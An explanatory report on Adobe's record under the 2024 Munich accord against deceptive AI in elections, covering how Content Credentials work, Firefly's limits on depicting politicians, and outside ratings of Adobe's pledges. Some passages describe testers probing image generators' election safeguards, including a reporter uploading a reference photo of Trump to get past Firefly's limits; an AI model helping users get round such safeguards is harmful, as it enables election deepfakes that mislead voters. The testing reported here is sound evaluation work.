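# Adobe's record under the 2024 Munich accord against deceptive AI in elections

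## What Adobe signed in February 2024 and how Content Credentials work

The Munich accord, officially the "Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections", is a voluntary agreement about AI-made fakes in election campaigns. Adobe and 19 other technology companies signed it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. Adobe makes Photoshop and the Firefly generative AI models, and runs Adobe Stock, a marketplace for images and video that also sells AI-generated work. Adobe's contribution centred on media literacy and Content Credentials, which are digitally signed records that travel with a file and list who or what made it, when, with which tools and whether AI was used.

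The launch release, the AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists Adobe alongside AI developers (Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Inflection AI, OpenAI, Stability AI), social networks (LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok, X) and the large technology groups Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It also lists the security firms McAfee and Trend Micro, the chip designer Arm, Nota, which makes AI tools for newsrooms, and Truepic, which authenticates images. The convener's page, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, adds seven companies that joined later, Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR, for a total of 27.

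The accord was timed for a year in which more than 40 countries, with over four billion people, were due to vote, just as convincing synthetic media had become cheap to make. Good Morning America reported that in January a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice had discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, and that deepfakes had circulated in Taiwan before its presidential election the same month.

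### The text and its eight commitments

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) defines deceptive AI election content as believable audio, video or pictures made with AI that either deceive people about how a candidate, an election official or another key figure in an election looked, sounded or acted, or misinform voters about the time, place or method of lawful voting.

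The accord's definition of deceptive AI election content excludes written text and "cheapfakes", which are manipulations made without AI, although the signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes. The definition therefore covers only some of the misleading images that people can make with Photoshop, Adobe's main product. It excludes a composite assembled by hand but can include a similar picture generated with Firefly.

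The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024". In plain words:

1. Develop and use technology that reduces the risk, such as watermarks or signed metadata, and work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated content.
2. Assess their own AI models for the risk that people will use them to make deceptive AI election content.
3. Seek to detect such content on their own online distribution platforms.
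4. Seek to deal appropriately with what they detect there, while safeguarding satire, art, education and political expression.
5. Share good practice, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals, with the rest of the industry.
6. Tell the public how they address such content.
7. Keep consulting civil society organisations, academics and other experts.
8. Support public awareness and resilience, for instance through education campaigns or open-source tools.

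The accord uses soft verbs: "supporting", "working toward" and "seeking to". Its goal for prevention is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions", and the "and/or" means a company could meet it by research alone. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) put the phrase "reasonable precautions" at the top of their Associated Press report, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*. The signatories did not promise to remove any deepfakes. For commitment 4, they gave examples such as publishing a policy or adding context to an AI-generated image.

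The accord has no auditor, reporting deadline or penalty, and the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, called its pledges "entirely unenforceable". The Munich Security Conference says it coordinates and supports the signatories and organises events, including a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable in Munich in February 2025.

The signatories listed seven goals before the eight commitments. One goal was evaluation, meaning collective efforts to learn from "the experiences and outcomes" of dealing with deceptive content, but none of the commitments addresses it. Commitment 2 concerns the risks of models, and commitment 6 concerns telling the public what a company does. A signatory could therefore carry out all eight without measuring whether its work had protected any voters.

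The accord also exempts models and demos for research or primarily business-to-business use. The signatories conceded in advance that no solution or combination of solutions could "fully mitigate" the risk, and the techniques they named included metadata and watermarking, which Adobe was relying on.

### What this asked of Adobe

Commitment 1, on technology, fits Adobe best. The signatories named the standard behind Content Credentials as an example of what would count, and Adobe had already been working on provenance (information about where a file came from and how it changed) for more than four years, so the promise is easy to keep. In the launch release, the companies described the accord as building on their "ongoing work". Commitment 2 applies to Firefly, at least in the version Adobe offers to the public, but the business-to-business exemption would cover any model it sells mainly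 to companies. Commitments 5 to 8 ask for sharing, openness, consultation and education, which any signatory can do whatever it sells.

It is unclear whether commitments 3 and 4 apply to Adobe. They concern content on a company's own distribution platforms, and the signatories limited the accord's reach to "large-scale social or publishing platforms". Adobe runs no mass social network, and the nearest thing it has is Adobe Stock. Including Stock seems the better reading, because commitment 3 depends on whether content is meant for public distribution and could pass for real, and a photorealistic stock image can easily meet both conditions. The argument against including it is that Stock is a shop, and voters see its pictures elsewhere, after a customer has published them. The text does not settle the question. In the launch release, the companies said only that the commitments apply "where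 they are relevant for services each company provides", which in practice left the decision to Adobe.

In that release, Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel and chief trust officer, welcomed the effort to "build the infrastructure we need to provide context" for what people see online. Rao also called for media literacy campaigns so that people know "they can't trust everything they see and hear online". These are commitments 1 and 8 of the accord. Rao did not mention detecting or taking down content.

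Some of the politicians in Munich hoped for more. The Munich Security Conference's account of the launch (2024) quoted US Senator Mark Warner, who took the companies' willingness to work on provenance and watermarking to mean that electorates "will recognize if there is a deepfake". Whether Content Credentials could help voters do that depends on how they work.

### Two organisations with similar names

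Adobe co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 and leads it. Its members include technology companies, media organisations and academics. The CAI promotes Content Credentials and supplies open-source tools for them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body within the Linux Foundation, writes the technical specification that any company's software must follow.

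According to *Content Credentials* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, C2PA formed in 2021 to unify the CAI with Project Origin, a similar effort under Microsoft and the BBC. By January 2025 the CAI had over 4,000 members and C2PA over 200, with Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony on C2PA's steering committee alongside Adobe. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, where signatories reported on their work up to September 2024, Adobe listed its part in founding both groups. Adobe helps write the C2PA standard, leads the CAI, which promotes it, and sells products that use it.

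### How a Content Credential works

Each credential, called a "manifest" in version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026), consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Software that supports the standard puts these together when it creates or exports a file.

Assertions are statements about the file, and can cover the camera, the software, a thumbnail or the edits. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), the specification has 20 standard types of assertion, and every credential needs at least two. One required assertion lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a field called the digital source type marks any action performed by an AI system. The other, which C2PA calls the hard binding, ties the credential to this particular file.

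The hard binding is a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA2-256, one of the functions that C2PA allows. Changing one bit of the data changes the number, and there is no practical way to construct other data with the same number. The software computes the file's hash and stores it. The credential usually sits inside the file, so the file's bytes are not final until the credential is. The software therefore leaves the credential's bytes out of the calculation and records which bytes it skipped.

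The claim then lists the assertions with a hash of each one. The software signs the claim with a private key and encloses a certificate, which links the matching public key to a named signer, as certificates do for secure websites. This one signature protects both the image and the assertions. If somebody alters a pixel, h no longer matches. If somebody deletes the words that mark the image as AI-generated, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. Changing the hash to match would invalidate the signature, which nobody can redo without the private key.

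According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), an add-on specification for people who want to attach their own identity, the ordinary C2PA signature comes from the vendor of the software or hardware, not from the person who made the picture. C2PA now separates "created" assertions, for which the signer is responsible, from "gathered" ones, which the software only passes along. A name that a user types in belongs with the gathered assertions. The older format, since retired, had a single list for all assertions.

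When someone edits a credentialed image in software that supports the standard, the software checks the existing credential, stores it in a new one as an "ingredient" and records the result of the check. It then lists the new actions, computes a new hash and signs the new credential. A viewer can follow this history backwards. But, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer, the earlier version of the image is usually no longer in the file, so nobody can recompute its hash, and the viewer has to rely on the result that the editing software recorded.

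To verify a file, a viewer's software takes the newest credential, checks the signature and certificate, compares the hashes of the assertions, and recomputes the hash of the content. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the credential or the content, though the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate also traces back to C2PA's Trust List. The third result is that the software finds no credential.

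C2PA added the Trust List to its specification in January 2024, but says it kept the list internally and unofficially until the launch of a public conformance programme. That programme opened in June 2025, after the elections the accord covered.

### The durable version

An ordinary credential is metadata, which is easily lost. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and a program or platform can discard it. Durable Content Credentials address this problem. The method in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* adds two things to the signed record.

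The invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that can survive cropping or a screenshot. It can hold very little data, so it carries only a short identifier and a pointer to an online copy of the credential. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from how the picture looks, much as a music-matching service recognises a song from a few seconds of sound. If the metadata is gone, the viewer's software reads the watermark, fetches the stored credential, uses the fingerprint to check that it belongs to this picture, and then verifies the signature as usual.

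Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints each make up for weaknesses in the others. People can strip metadata and remove or forge watermarks, and fingerprints match only approximately. *Building Safe and Fair Generative AI upon the Three Pillars of Provenance* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024), a paper from Adobe, argues for combining the three.

But a recovered credential is weaker evidence than an embedded one. A screenshot has different bytes from the original, so the exact hash cannot match, and the only link is a strong resemblance between the screenshot and a picture that somebody signed. Recovery also depends on a stored copy and on software that looks for it. The CAI wrote that technology providers were "just beginning" to implement the approach.

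### One image from Firefly to a voter

Suppose a user has Firefly generate a photorealistic picture of a mayoral candidate accepting an envelope of cash. Firefly attaches a credential containing the action "created", a label identifying the source as generative AI, the picture's hash h₁, and Adobe's signature. The user opens the picture in Photoshop, with credentials switched on, and adds a company logo to the envelope. On export, Photoshop checks Firefly's credential, stores it as an ingredient in a new credential, records the edit, computes a new hash h₂, and signs the new credential.

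A voter receives that exact file and uploads it to the CAI's free checking site. The site recomputes the hash, gets h₂, and confirms the signature. It shows Adobe as the signer, the time, the two tools and the use of AI. For h₁, the site relies only on what Photoshop recorded. A voter who completes this check knows that the picture came from a generator, which is close to the best result the system can give.

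The voter now knows who signed which statements and that the file has not changed since, but not whether the candidate took the money. Here the AI mark gives a strong hint, but somebody could print the picture and photograph the print with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera would sign an accurate record of a photograph taken on a certain day, and the scene would still be false. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". Rao promised more in a post for the software trade association BSA later in 2024, looking forward to a time when people would "know instantly whether something they see online is real or fake", but nothing in the specification supports that promise.

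If the user posts a screenshot instead, the checking software finds no embedded credential, and the voter learns nothing unless a watermark leads the software to a stored copy. The result would be the same for a fake from a generator that never attached credentials, or for a real photograph from an ordinary phone. The standard is opt-in, and people who set out to deceive voters, the accord's main concern, have good reason not to use it.

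C2PA has been inconsistent about how a voter should treat a file without a credential. In the explainer, it answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such media and adds that nobody should draw conclusions from the absence alone. In its 2026 guidance, it advises readers to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously". The NSA and its partners agreed with the explainer, since people may leave provenance out for privacy or because their equipment does not support it.

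Missing Content Credentials are some evidence of a fake only when a candidate's office signs everything it publishes. The NSA and its partners argued that a forger would then find it harder to pass off an unsigned fake as the candidate's own. This helps against a counterfeit campaign video but does little against the picture of the envelope, because nobody would expect the candidate to have published it.

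## What Adobe did during the 2024 elections

The most election-specific work that Adobe reported after signing the accord was at the US party conventions in the summer of 2024. Content Credentials help most when a candidate's office signs everything it publishes, and Adobe tried to get the parties to start using them. In its statement for the AI Elections Accord's progress update that September, Adobe wrote that it had worked with the conventions to encourage the use of credentials, and had helped them add "verifiable attribution" to official campaign materials made there. The Brennan Center (2025), summarising a letter from Adobe to Senator Warner, lists work with both the Democratic and Republican national committees.

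The results are hard to judge because Adobe did not say how many pictures or videos the parties signed, or where voters could have seen them. Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI*, a blog post from the same month, opens with a mock-up of a campaign attaching credentials to its material, but no real campaign appears in the post. Even wide use at the conventions would probably have done little against forgeries, since a convention lasts only four days in a campaign of many months.

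News photographers made the better-documented use of Content Credentials in elections. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and the photo agency Obturador attached credentials to news pictures from the Mexican, Canadian, Indian and US elections for the German Marshall Fund's *The 2024 Elections Content Credentials Repository*. The Fund called the project the first demonstration of such technology in global elections.

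### Advice to government

According to the Brennan Center's summary, Adobe also recommended national standards to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, and worked with the White House on adding provenance to official documents. The FEC made no new regulation on AI before the election. Its commissioners voted on 19 September not to open a rulemaking on AI in campaign advertisements, and instead adopted an interpretive rule explaining how the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

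The Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, had proposed that political advertisements disclose their use of AI. According to Radio Ink's *Adobe Advocates For FCC AI Ad Disclosure Rule, With A Catch* (2024), Adobe met the staff of two commissioners and asked the agency to build Content Credentials into the rule. Broadcasters objected that the rule would burden radio and television stations. The last deadline for public replies was 11 October, less than four weeks before election day, so the proposal had very little time to affect that year's advertising.

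Adobe wrote in its September post that the Defense Department had recently become the first federal agency to adopt credentials. The department added them to the images in DVIDS, its online library of material about US military operations. A visitor can click an icon to see when and where a picture was taken. Adobe argued that this openness matters especially during election cycles. That may be right, but the pictures show the armed forces, and the project would have made as much sense in a year without an election.

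### Credentials in Adobe's own products

Firefly attached credentials to its images automatically, while users of Adobe's photo editors, Photoshop and Lightroom, chose whether to add them. Adobe included both practices in its progress statement but did not say when either began. The automatic labels were in place before the summer's campaigns. ZDNET's *What are Content Credentials?*, reported from an Adobe conference in spring 2024, already describes them as a standard part of Firefly. At that conference, Adobe announced that it was extending credentials to more of its creative and business software.

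It is not entirely clear whether Adobe automatically labelled images that were only partly made with AI. In its report for 2024 under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, Adobe wrote that it automatically attaches credentials to "wholly generated" Firefly content. The Brennan Center's summary of the letter to Warner also includes images changed with Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that uses AI to add or replace part of an image. The difference matters for elections because someone trying to put a real candidate in a false scene would naturally start with a real photograph.

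Adobe was further behind on video. Its progress statement includes a new open-source video player that displays credentials, but the player is useful only for videos that have them, and Adobe's own editor, Premiere Pro, did not yet add them. Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024), dated 14 October, still lists credentials for Premiere Pro among the company's plans. The progress statement does not mention audio, although the best-known American fake of that year, the Biden robocall, was a sound recording.

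### Whether Firefly could depict a politician

Adobe also said that Firefly could not produce a recognisable politician. Adobe had trained the model on its own stock library and public-domain works, not on images collected from the open internet. Deepa Subramaniam, a marketing vice president, told ZDNET that Firefly "couldn't create" Donald Trump because its training data had essentially never included him. (ZDNET disclosed that Adobe paid for its reporter's travel to the conference.) Ely Greenfield, the chief technology officer for Adobe's digital media business, made the same claim about Trump and Biden. According to The Stack's *Adobe’s new generative AI model won’t give you an image*, Adobe had left both men out deliberately, to avoid convincing but misleading pictures.

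A model that has never seen a face labeled with a name cannot draw that face from the name. But "never seen" is a strong claim about a very large collection of images. Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'* covers a Bloomberg investigation which found that the collection included pictures from Midjourney, a rival generator. Adobe replied that it moderates every image submitted to Adobe Stock, including the small share made with AI. Bloomberg's finding does not show that pictures of politicians got in, but it does mean that Adobe's claim depends on how well its moderators filtered contributors' pictures.

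Firefly also seems to have had a second safeguard, a filter on requests. On 14 November 2024, a user complained on Adobe's forum that Firefly had refused to draw an emoji with Donald Trump's hair because the request broke its content rules (wallander, 2024, *Refine your content policies, please*). When GZERO Media tried Firefly's video generator in early 2025, the tool would not show Trump because of rules about politics, and produced a different man. A filter makes Adobe's claim about the training data harder to check from outside, since a tester who types "Trump" may never learn what the model would have drawn without it.

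Users can get around missing training data by uploading a reference photograph of the face they want. In April 2024, a reporter for The Stack tried this with a test version of Firefly Image 3, uploading a picture of Trump and asking for the same person eating a burger. The resulting image showed a man who was not Trump. This counts in Adobe's favour, but The Stack called the test rudimentary, and it seems to have involved a single request.

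Larger studies did not test Firefly. In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran 40 election prompts through each of four image generators (Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator) for its report *Fake Image Factories*. The generators produced election disinformation in 41 percent of the 160 attempts.

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) ran a more thorough test in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They turned news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts and sent them all to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November. OpenAI blocked 17 percent of the requests and removed politicians' names from nearly all the others before generating images. StarryAI blocked none. Stability AI, which had signed the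 accord, blocked almost none until two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64 percent with no clear change in its policy. Since a company's safeguards can change that much in a week, a quick check of Firefly in April is weak evidence of how it behaved in November.

The accord also covers more than images of well-known people. A photorealistic image of a polling station with a "closed" notice on the door would count as false information about voting, and a generator can make one even if it was never trained on pictures of politicians. Adobe's main protection against images like that was the credential.

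### Rules for sellers and advertisers

Most of Adobe Stock's rules on AI are older than the accord. iClarified's *Adobe to Sell Stock Images Generated By AI* (2022) reports that from December 2022 Adobe required contributors to label AI-generated submissions, and that pictures of identifiable people still needed the subject's permission (a release).

In late 2023, VICE found AI-generated scenes of the war in Gaza and Israel on sale at Adobe Stock, and at least one had begun to circulate elsewhere as a real photograph. According to DIYPhotography's *Adobe Stock sharpens rules over AI images illustrating real events*, Adobe then barred contributors from giving AI images titles that suggest an actual newsworthy event, and barred customers from using stock pictures to mislead in editorial work. Adobe (2024) listed these two rules in almost the same words among its "critical changes" for Stock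 in September 2024.

Adobe tightened its guidance for Stock contributors again in July 2024. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024) reports that contributors could not put the names of artists, known people or fictional characters in prompts, titles or keywords. The context was artists' rights and a rise in rule-breaking submissions, but the guidelines would also bar a seller from offering a fake picture of a candidate under the candidate's name. How often Adobe applied them this way is unknown, because it gave no count of election images refused or removed, and its progress statement does not mention Stock.

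Adobe Advertising Cloud, a service through which businesses buy online advertising space, has not accepted political content since summer 2020. In its EU report for 2024, Adobe wrote that it had added 15 domains to a blocklist of sites that spread false information. The blocklist applies by default, but advertisers can opt out. Adobe also reported that it had found no advertiser in breach of its rules on disinformation, removed no advertisements on those grounds and received no appeals. In the web version, *Report March 2025* (2025), Adobe answered "no" to the question of whether it had introduced any new measures to keep advertising money away from disinformation.

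Adobe's counts of zero deceptive political advertisements are unsurprising, because a service that turns away political advertisers should find few. The counts would be more informative if Adobe had also reported how many advertisements it checked.

### Lessons and surveys

Adobe cited a media literacy curriculum from the CAI as part of its work on the accord's promise to raise public awareness. The CAI and Adobe's education team updated it in February 2024 with material on generative AI. According to Adobe's EU report, the lessons follow school standards, introduce students to the technology and guide them in discussing it critically. The wider aim is to teach the public about deepfakes, the need for scepticism and the tools for checking what they see. Adobe signed the accord in mid-February, so the update was probably already under way.

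Nobody outside Adobe can tell how many people the lessons reached. Adobe left blank the spaces on the EU's form for the number of times people saw or used a resource, the number of activities, the reach of campaigns and the number of participants. The audience also fits the accord awkwardly, because it consists of students, and many of those at school were too young to vote in 2024.

On 18 April, Adobe (2024) released its Future of Trust Study. The research firm Advanis had surveyed 2,012 people in the United States, 2,002 in the United Kingdom, 1,043 in France and 1,020 in Germany during March. Eighty percent of the Americans thought that misinformation and harmful deepfakes would affect future elections, as did 78 percent of the British, 70 percent of the Germans and 67 percent of the French. In each country, between 72 and 83 percent wanted to prohibit candidates from using generative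 AI in their promotional content.

In September Adobe (2024) followed this with the Authenticity in the Age of AI Study, for which Advanis surveyed 2,002 Americans in August. Ninety-four percent were concerned that misinformation would affect the coming election, and 44 percent said misinformation had misled them in the past three months. Ninety-five percent thought it was important to see attribution details on election content, such as who made a picture and whether they used AI.

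For both surveys, Advanis used opt-in samples of volunteers rather than random samples of the population, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. In September, Adobe reported one trend from the two surveys, a "23% increase" since March in Americans who had cut back on a social media platform because of misinformation. The share had risen nine percentage points, from 39 to 48 percent, and some of that rise could come from differences between the two groups of volunteers.

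The larger problem with using these surveys as evidence of Adobe's work is that they measured people's worries and their desire for more information about what they see online. Neither release includes results on whether respondents had ever seen a Content Credential, opened one or judged a picture differently because of it. The figures suggest demand for a product like Adobe's, and both releases use the public's concern to call for wider adoption of credentials. An election-year survey that asked about actual use would have been easy to run and far more informative.

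### What Adobe told the EU about elections

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation gave Adobe a more formal way to report on its election work than the accord did. Adobe had joined the code in June 2022, and it filed a separate report on the June 2024 European Parliament elections. Under the guidelines printed in that report, companies should describe the measures they took for that vote or explain how their general measures worked in it.

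Adobe filled in one entry about its actions. The entry describes the Munich accord, repeats its definition of deceptive content and copies out its first commitment, on technology. It does not mention Firefly, Photoshop, any European country or any party. Under "threats observed", Adobe repeated the accord's definition, which lists things that might happen. Adobe left the spaces for policy changes and impact blank.

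According to the form, readers should not treat missing information as a failing in itself, and companies without a very large platform could delete the parts that did not apply to them. Adobe had no social network on which to count fake videos of candidates. But the entry it did complete is in the section on empowering users, where its provenance work belongs, and in it Adobe made a promise instead of describing what it had done.

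Adobe published its report on the whole of 2024 in March 2025, after the elections. The election section has nearly the same text as before, with some verbs moved into the past tense, and the impact field is again empty. The rest of the report is more informative: Adobe describes a full-time provenance team of engineers, designers and staff who promote adoption, and says that it chairs C2PA's technical working group. Adobe put real resources into building a general system, but the report does not connect them to any particular election.

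### Why CAI membership does not measure use

Adobe reported the size of the CAI more consistently than any other figure. In its statement for the accord's progress update, Adobe put membership at more than 3,300 and said it had helped the CAI grow since the signing, but gave no starting figure. Adobe (2024) reported over 3,700 members on 8 October. The report on 2024 gives more than 4,000, and the summary of Adobe's latest EU report gives more than 5,500.

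Those numbers reflect growing interest in provenance, which the accord asked its signatories to encourage, but they do not measure how many members attach credentials to what they publish. Andy Parsons, who runs the CAI at Adobe, made this distinction when he told ZDNET that some large brands had joined to "actually implement" the technology and not just to lend their logos.

A camera maker could commit to Content Credentials long before it released a camera that supported them. In September 2024 Adobe wrote that more than 90 percent of digital camera makers had committed to Content Credentials, counting Nikon, Canon, Sony, Fujifilm and Leica as members of the CAI, C2PA or both. By then Leica had released two cameras with credentials built in, Sony had added support to three of its models that spring, and Fujifilm had said it intended to add support. Nikon's first camera with credentials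 does not appear until Adobe's *Report March 2026* (2026), well after the 2024 elections.

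## How outsiders judged Adobe and the other signatories

Campaign groups criticised the accord from the day the companies signed it. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), a statement from a US media campaign group, described it as "more empty promises". Nora Benavidez, the group's senior counsel, said technology companies make vague pledges before every election and do not fully keep them. Free Press had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped in the year to November 2023, including rules on false claims about the 2020 vote. Accountable Tech (2024), another campaign group, blamed the industry for rushing out AI products with little regard for disinformation.

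Free Press was mostly addressing social networks that had laid off their moderators, so much of its criticism does not fit Adobe. But Benavidez also said that companies "can't simply tech around this problem" and need people to review content, which applies to Adobe because its main offering was a technical standard.

Lawrence Norden, who directs the Brennan Center's work on elections, wanted regular progress reports. In Governing, a magazine about state and local government, he asked whether the companies would report at least quarterly on what they were doing and how much they were investing. A longer Brennan Center critique, which he wrote with the scholar David Evan Harris, asked for monthly reports on the results of risk assessments, the money and full-time staff assigned to identifying AI-generated material, and how often companies stopped users from making election content. Adobe published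 one progress statement for the accord, in September 2024, and the only figure in it is the CAI's membership.

In May, Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked in CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024) what exactly the companies were doing and how well it worked. Over the next nine months, Senator Mark Warner and the Brennan Center learned some of what the companies were doing, but very little about how well it worked.

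### Warner's letters

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had welcomed the accord in Munich. By May he was telling reporters it was time for AI companies to "show us the beef". On 14 May he wrote to every signatory except ZEFR and gave them ten days to answer nine questions.

The letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), opens with a question that could hardly have suited Adobe better: what was the company doing to attach content credentials to media made with its products? Warner also asked about:

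- public education in countries holding elections, including engagement rates
- help for independent media and civil society groups
- contact with candidates and election officials
- tools for detecting AI-generated content
- ways for victims of impersonation to complain
- information-sharing between platforms

None of the nine questions covered whether a company had assessed its own models for election risks, the accord's second commitment. This omission later affected Adobe's rating.

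MeriTalk (2024) reported that Warner published 19 replies on 7 August. A reply from ElevenLabs later brought the list to 20. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not respond. Microsoft answered for its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn.

Senator Mark Warner accepted that many companies had clear policies and tested their products before release, but found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced those policies (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down*, 2024). He also found that few companies gave users a clear way to report impersonation or have it corrected. With the election less than 100 days away, he was most worried about the lack of robust, standardised ways for companies to share information about harmful content.

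Warner did not grade companies individually, but one of his complaints seems to fit Adobe. He wrote that companies had dealt extensively with national legislators and regulators but had made little sustained effort to work with local media, civic institutions and election officials. Nearly all the political contacts that Adobe reported were national: the FEC, the White House and the two party committees.

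### Adobe's reply

Adobe told Warner that it did not believe detection tools were accurate enough yet and was concentrating on provenance instead, according to the Brennan Center's summary. It said it supported research into detection and would use such tools once they were reliable.

The reply also described how Adobe handled AI-generated work on Adobe Stock. The marketplace read standard identifiers in submitted files and required contributors to label AI-generated work. It attached Content Credentials to AI-generated files that customers downloaded. Users could report violations of the terms of service, and Adobe could remove an offender's profile. On openness, Adobe pointed to its transparency centre and its yearly reports on government requests. It also said it had helped other organisations with engineering work on credentials, and it listed lesson plans and a newsletter on media literacy.

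Adobe's caution about detection was reasonable for a tool meant to recognise fakes from any source. Recognising a company's own output is easier, and two other signatories had worked on tools to do it. ElevenLabs had released a classifier for speech made with its products, and OpenAI was developing one for images from its DALL-E 3 generator. Adobe relied on credentials to identify Firefly's images. A classifier could have complemented them, since it might still have worked on a screenshot that had lost its credentials.

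### The Senate hearing in September

Adobe was also expected to face public questioning by Warner's committee. Singh (2024) reported in *Tech firm executives to testify before US Senate about election threats* (Reuters, 11 September) that an Adobe representative would appear a week later, alongside executives from Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

Two days before the hearing, Keesing, Neikrie and colleagues (2024) published questions for senators in *Senate Intel Hearing*, drawing on a forum of security, technology and election experts. They suggested asking Adobe how it monitored its products for election deepfakes, whether any measurable outcomes or case studies showed that the CAI and the C2PA standard had helped to prevent misinformation, and whether its education campaigns had reached their intended audiences.

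No Adobe witness took part. The official record, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2025), lists Kent Walker of Alphabet, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta. It is unclear why Adobe was absent. Another version of the Reuters story, Singh's *Tech Firms to Testify Before US Senate About Election Threats*, names only the other three companies' executives as confirmed, so Adobe's attendance may never have been confirmed. Warner's office said X was absent because it had "declined to send an appropriate witness", NBC Philadelphia reported.

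At the hearing, Warner called the signatories' follow-through "uneven". Some had answered his letters with specifics, he said, and others had ignored them.

### How the Brennan Center rated the companies

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published that February, rates all 27 signatories on all eight commitments. It draws on three opportunities that companies had to report their work:

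1. Warner's letter of May 2024.
2. The accord's own progress page of September 2024.
3. A request that the Brennan Center sent to every signatory in December 2024, which 12 companies answered.

The Brennan Center rated each company on each commitment for every opportunity it had to report. "Met" required specific actions covering most of the examples in the accord. "Partially met" meant that the company gave some evidence but too little detail, and "not met" meant that it published no report or left the commitment out of it. Google, for example, received "partially met" when it wrote that it supported media literacy efforts, but "met" when it described a €25 million investment and information panels for voters.

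The raters used a fourth label, "not applicable", for commitments that a company could not reasonably carry out with its products. According to the Brennan Center's *Appendix* (2025), they also used it whenever a company said that a commitment did not apply to its operations.

The raters read only what companies had submitted and the web pages linked in those submissions. They assumed good faith and did not check any claims. For the composite score, they took the best of a company's three ratings on each commitment, so a company's score could not fall if it later said nothing about a commitment.

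### Adobe's ratings

Adobe used two of its three opportunities and did not answer the December request.

| Commitment | Warner letter | Progress page | Brennan request | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Met | Met | No reply | Met |
| 2. Assessing models | Not met | Not met | No reply | Not met |
| 3. Detecting content | Partially met | Not met | No reply | Partially met |
| 4. Addressing content | Partially met | Not met | No reply | Partially met |
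| 5. Working with industry | Met | Met | No reply | Met |
| 6. Transparency | Partially met | Not met | No reply | Partially met |
| 7. Consulting experts | Met | Partially met | No reply | Met |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | No reply | Met |

Adobe's composite ratings, published in February 2025, are the same as the ratings for its reply to Warner, which he released three months before the US election. The progress page that Adobe wrote after the summer did not improve any of them.

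The raters marked Adobe down mostly for missing information. On assessing models, Adobe mentioned no evaluations. On detection, it described little beyond contributors' own labels at Adobe Stock, and did not say what its audit system could do or whether it moderated content. On addressing deceptive content, the raters found no rules specifically about elections or misinformation, and no content policy or enforcement for Firefly. They judged that Adobe's transparency centre mostly covered general content policies and government requests, with little on the safety of its generative AI.

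The "met" rating on commitment 7 looks generous. The raters noted that Adobe had named no specific collaborators and had engaged with outside groups only indirectly, through the CAI. Arm, the chip designer, got a partial rating on the same commitment because it gave too little detail about its involvement. Adobe's direct contact with the FEC and the party committees may explain the difference, but the commitment's text is about civil society, academics and other experts.

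### Adobe beside six other companies

The composites of six other signatories show where Adobe was unusual.

| Commitment | Adobe | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Met | Met | Partial | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| 2. Assessing models | Not met | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| 3. Detecting content | Partial | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partial |
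| 4. Addressing content | Partial | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 5. Working with industry | Met | Partial | Partial | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| 6. Transparency | Partial | Not met | Met | Met | Partial | Met | Partial |
| 7. Consulting experts | Met | Met | Partial | Met | Met | Met | Partial |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | Met | Partial |

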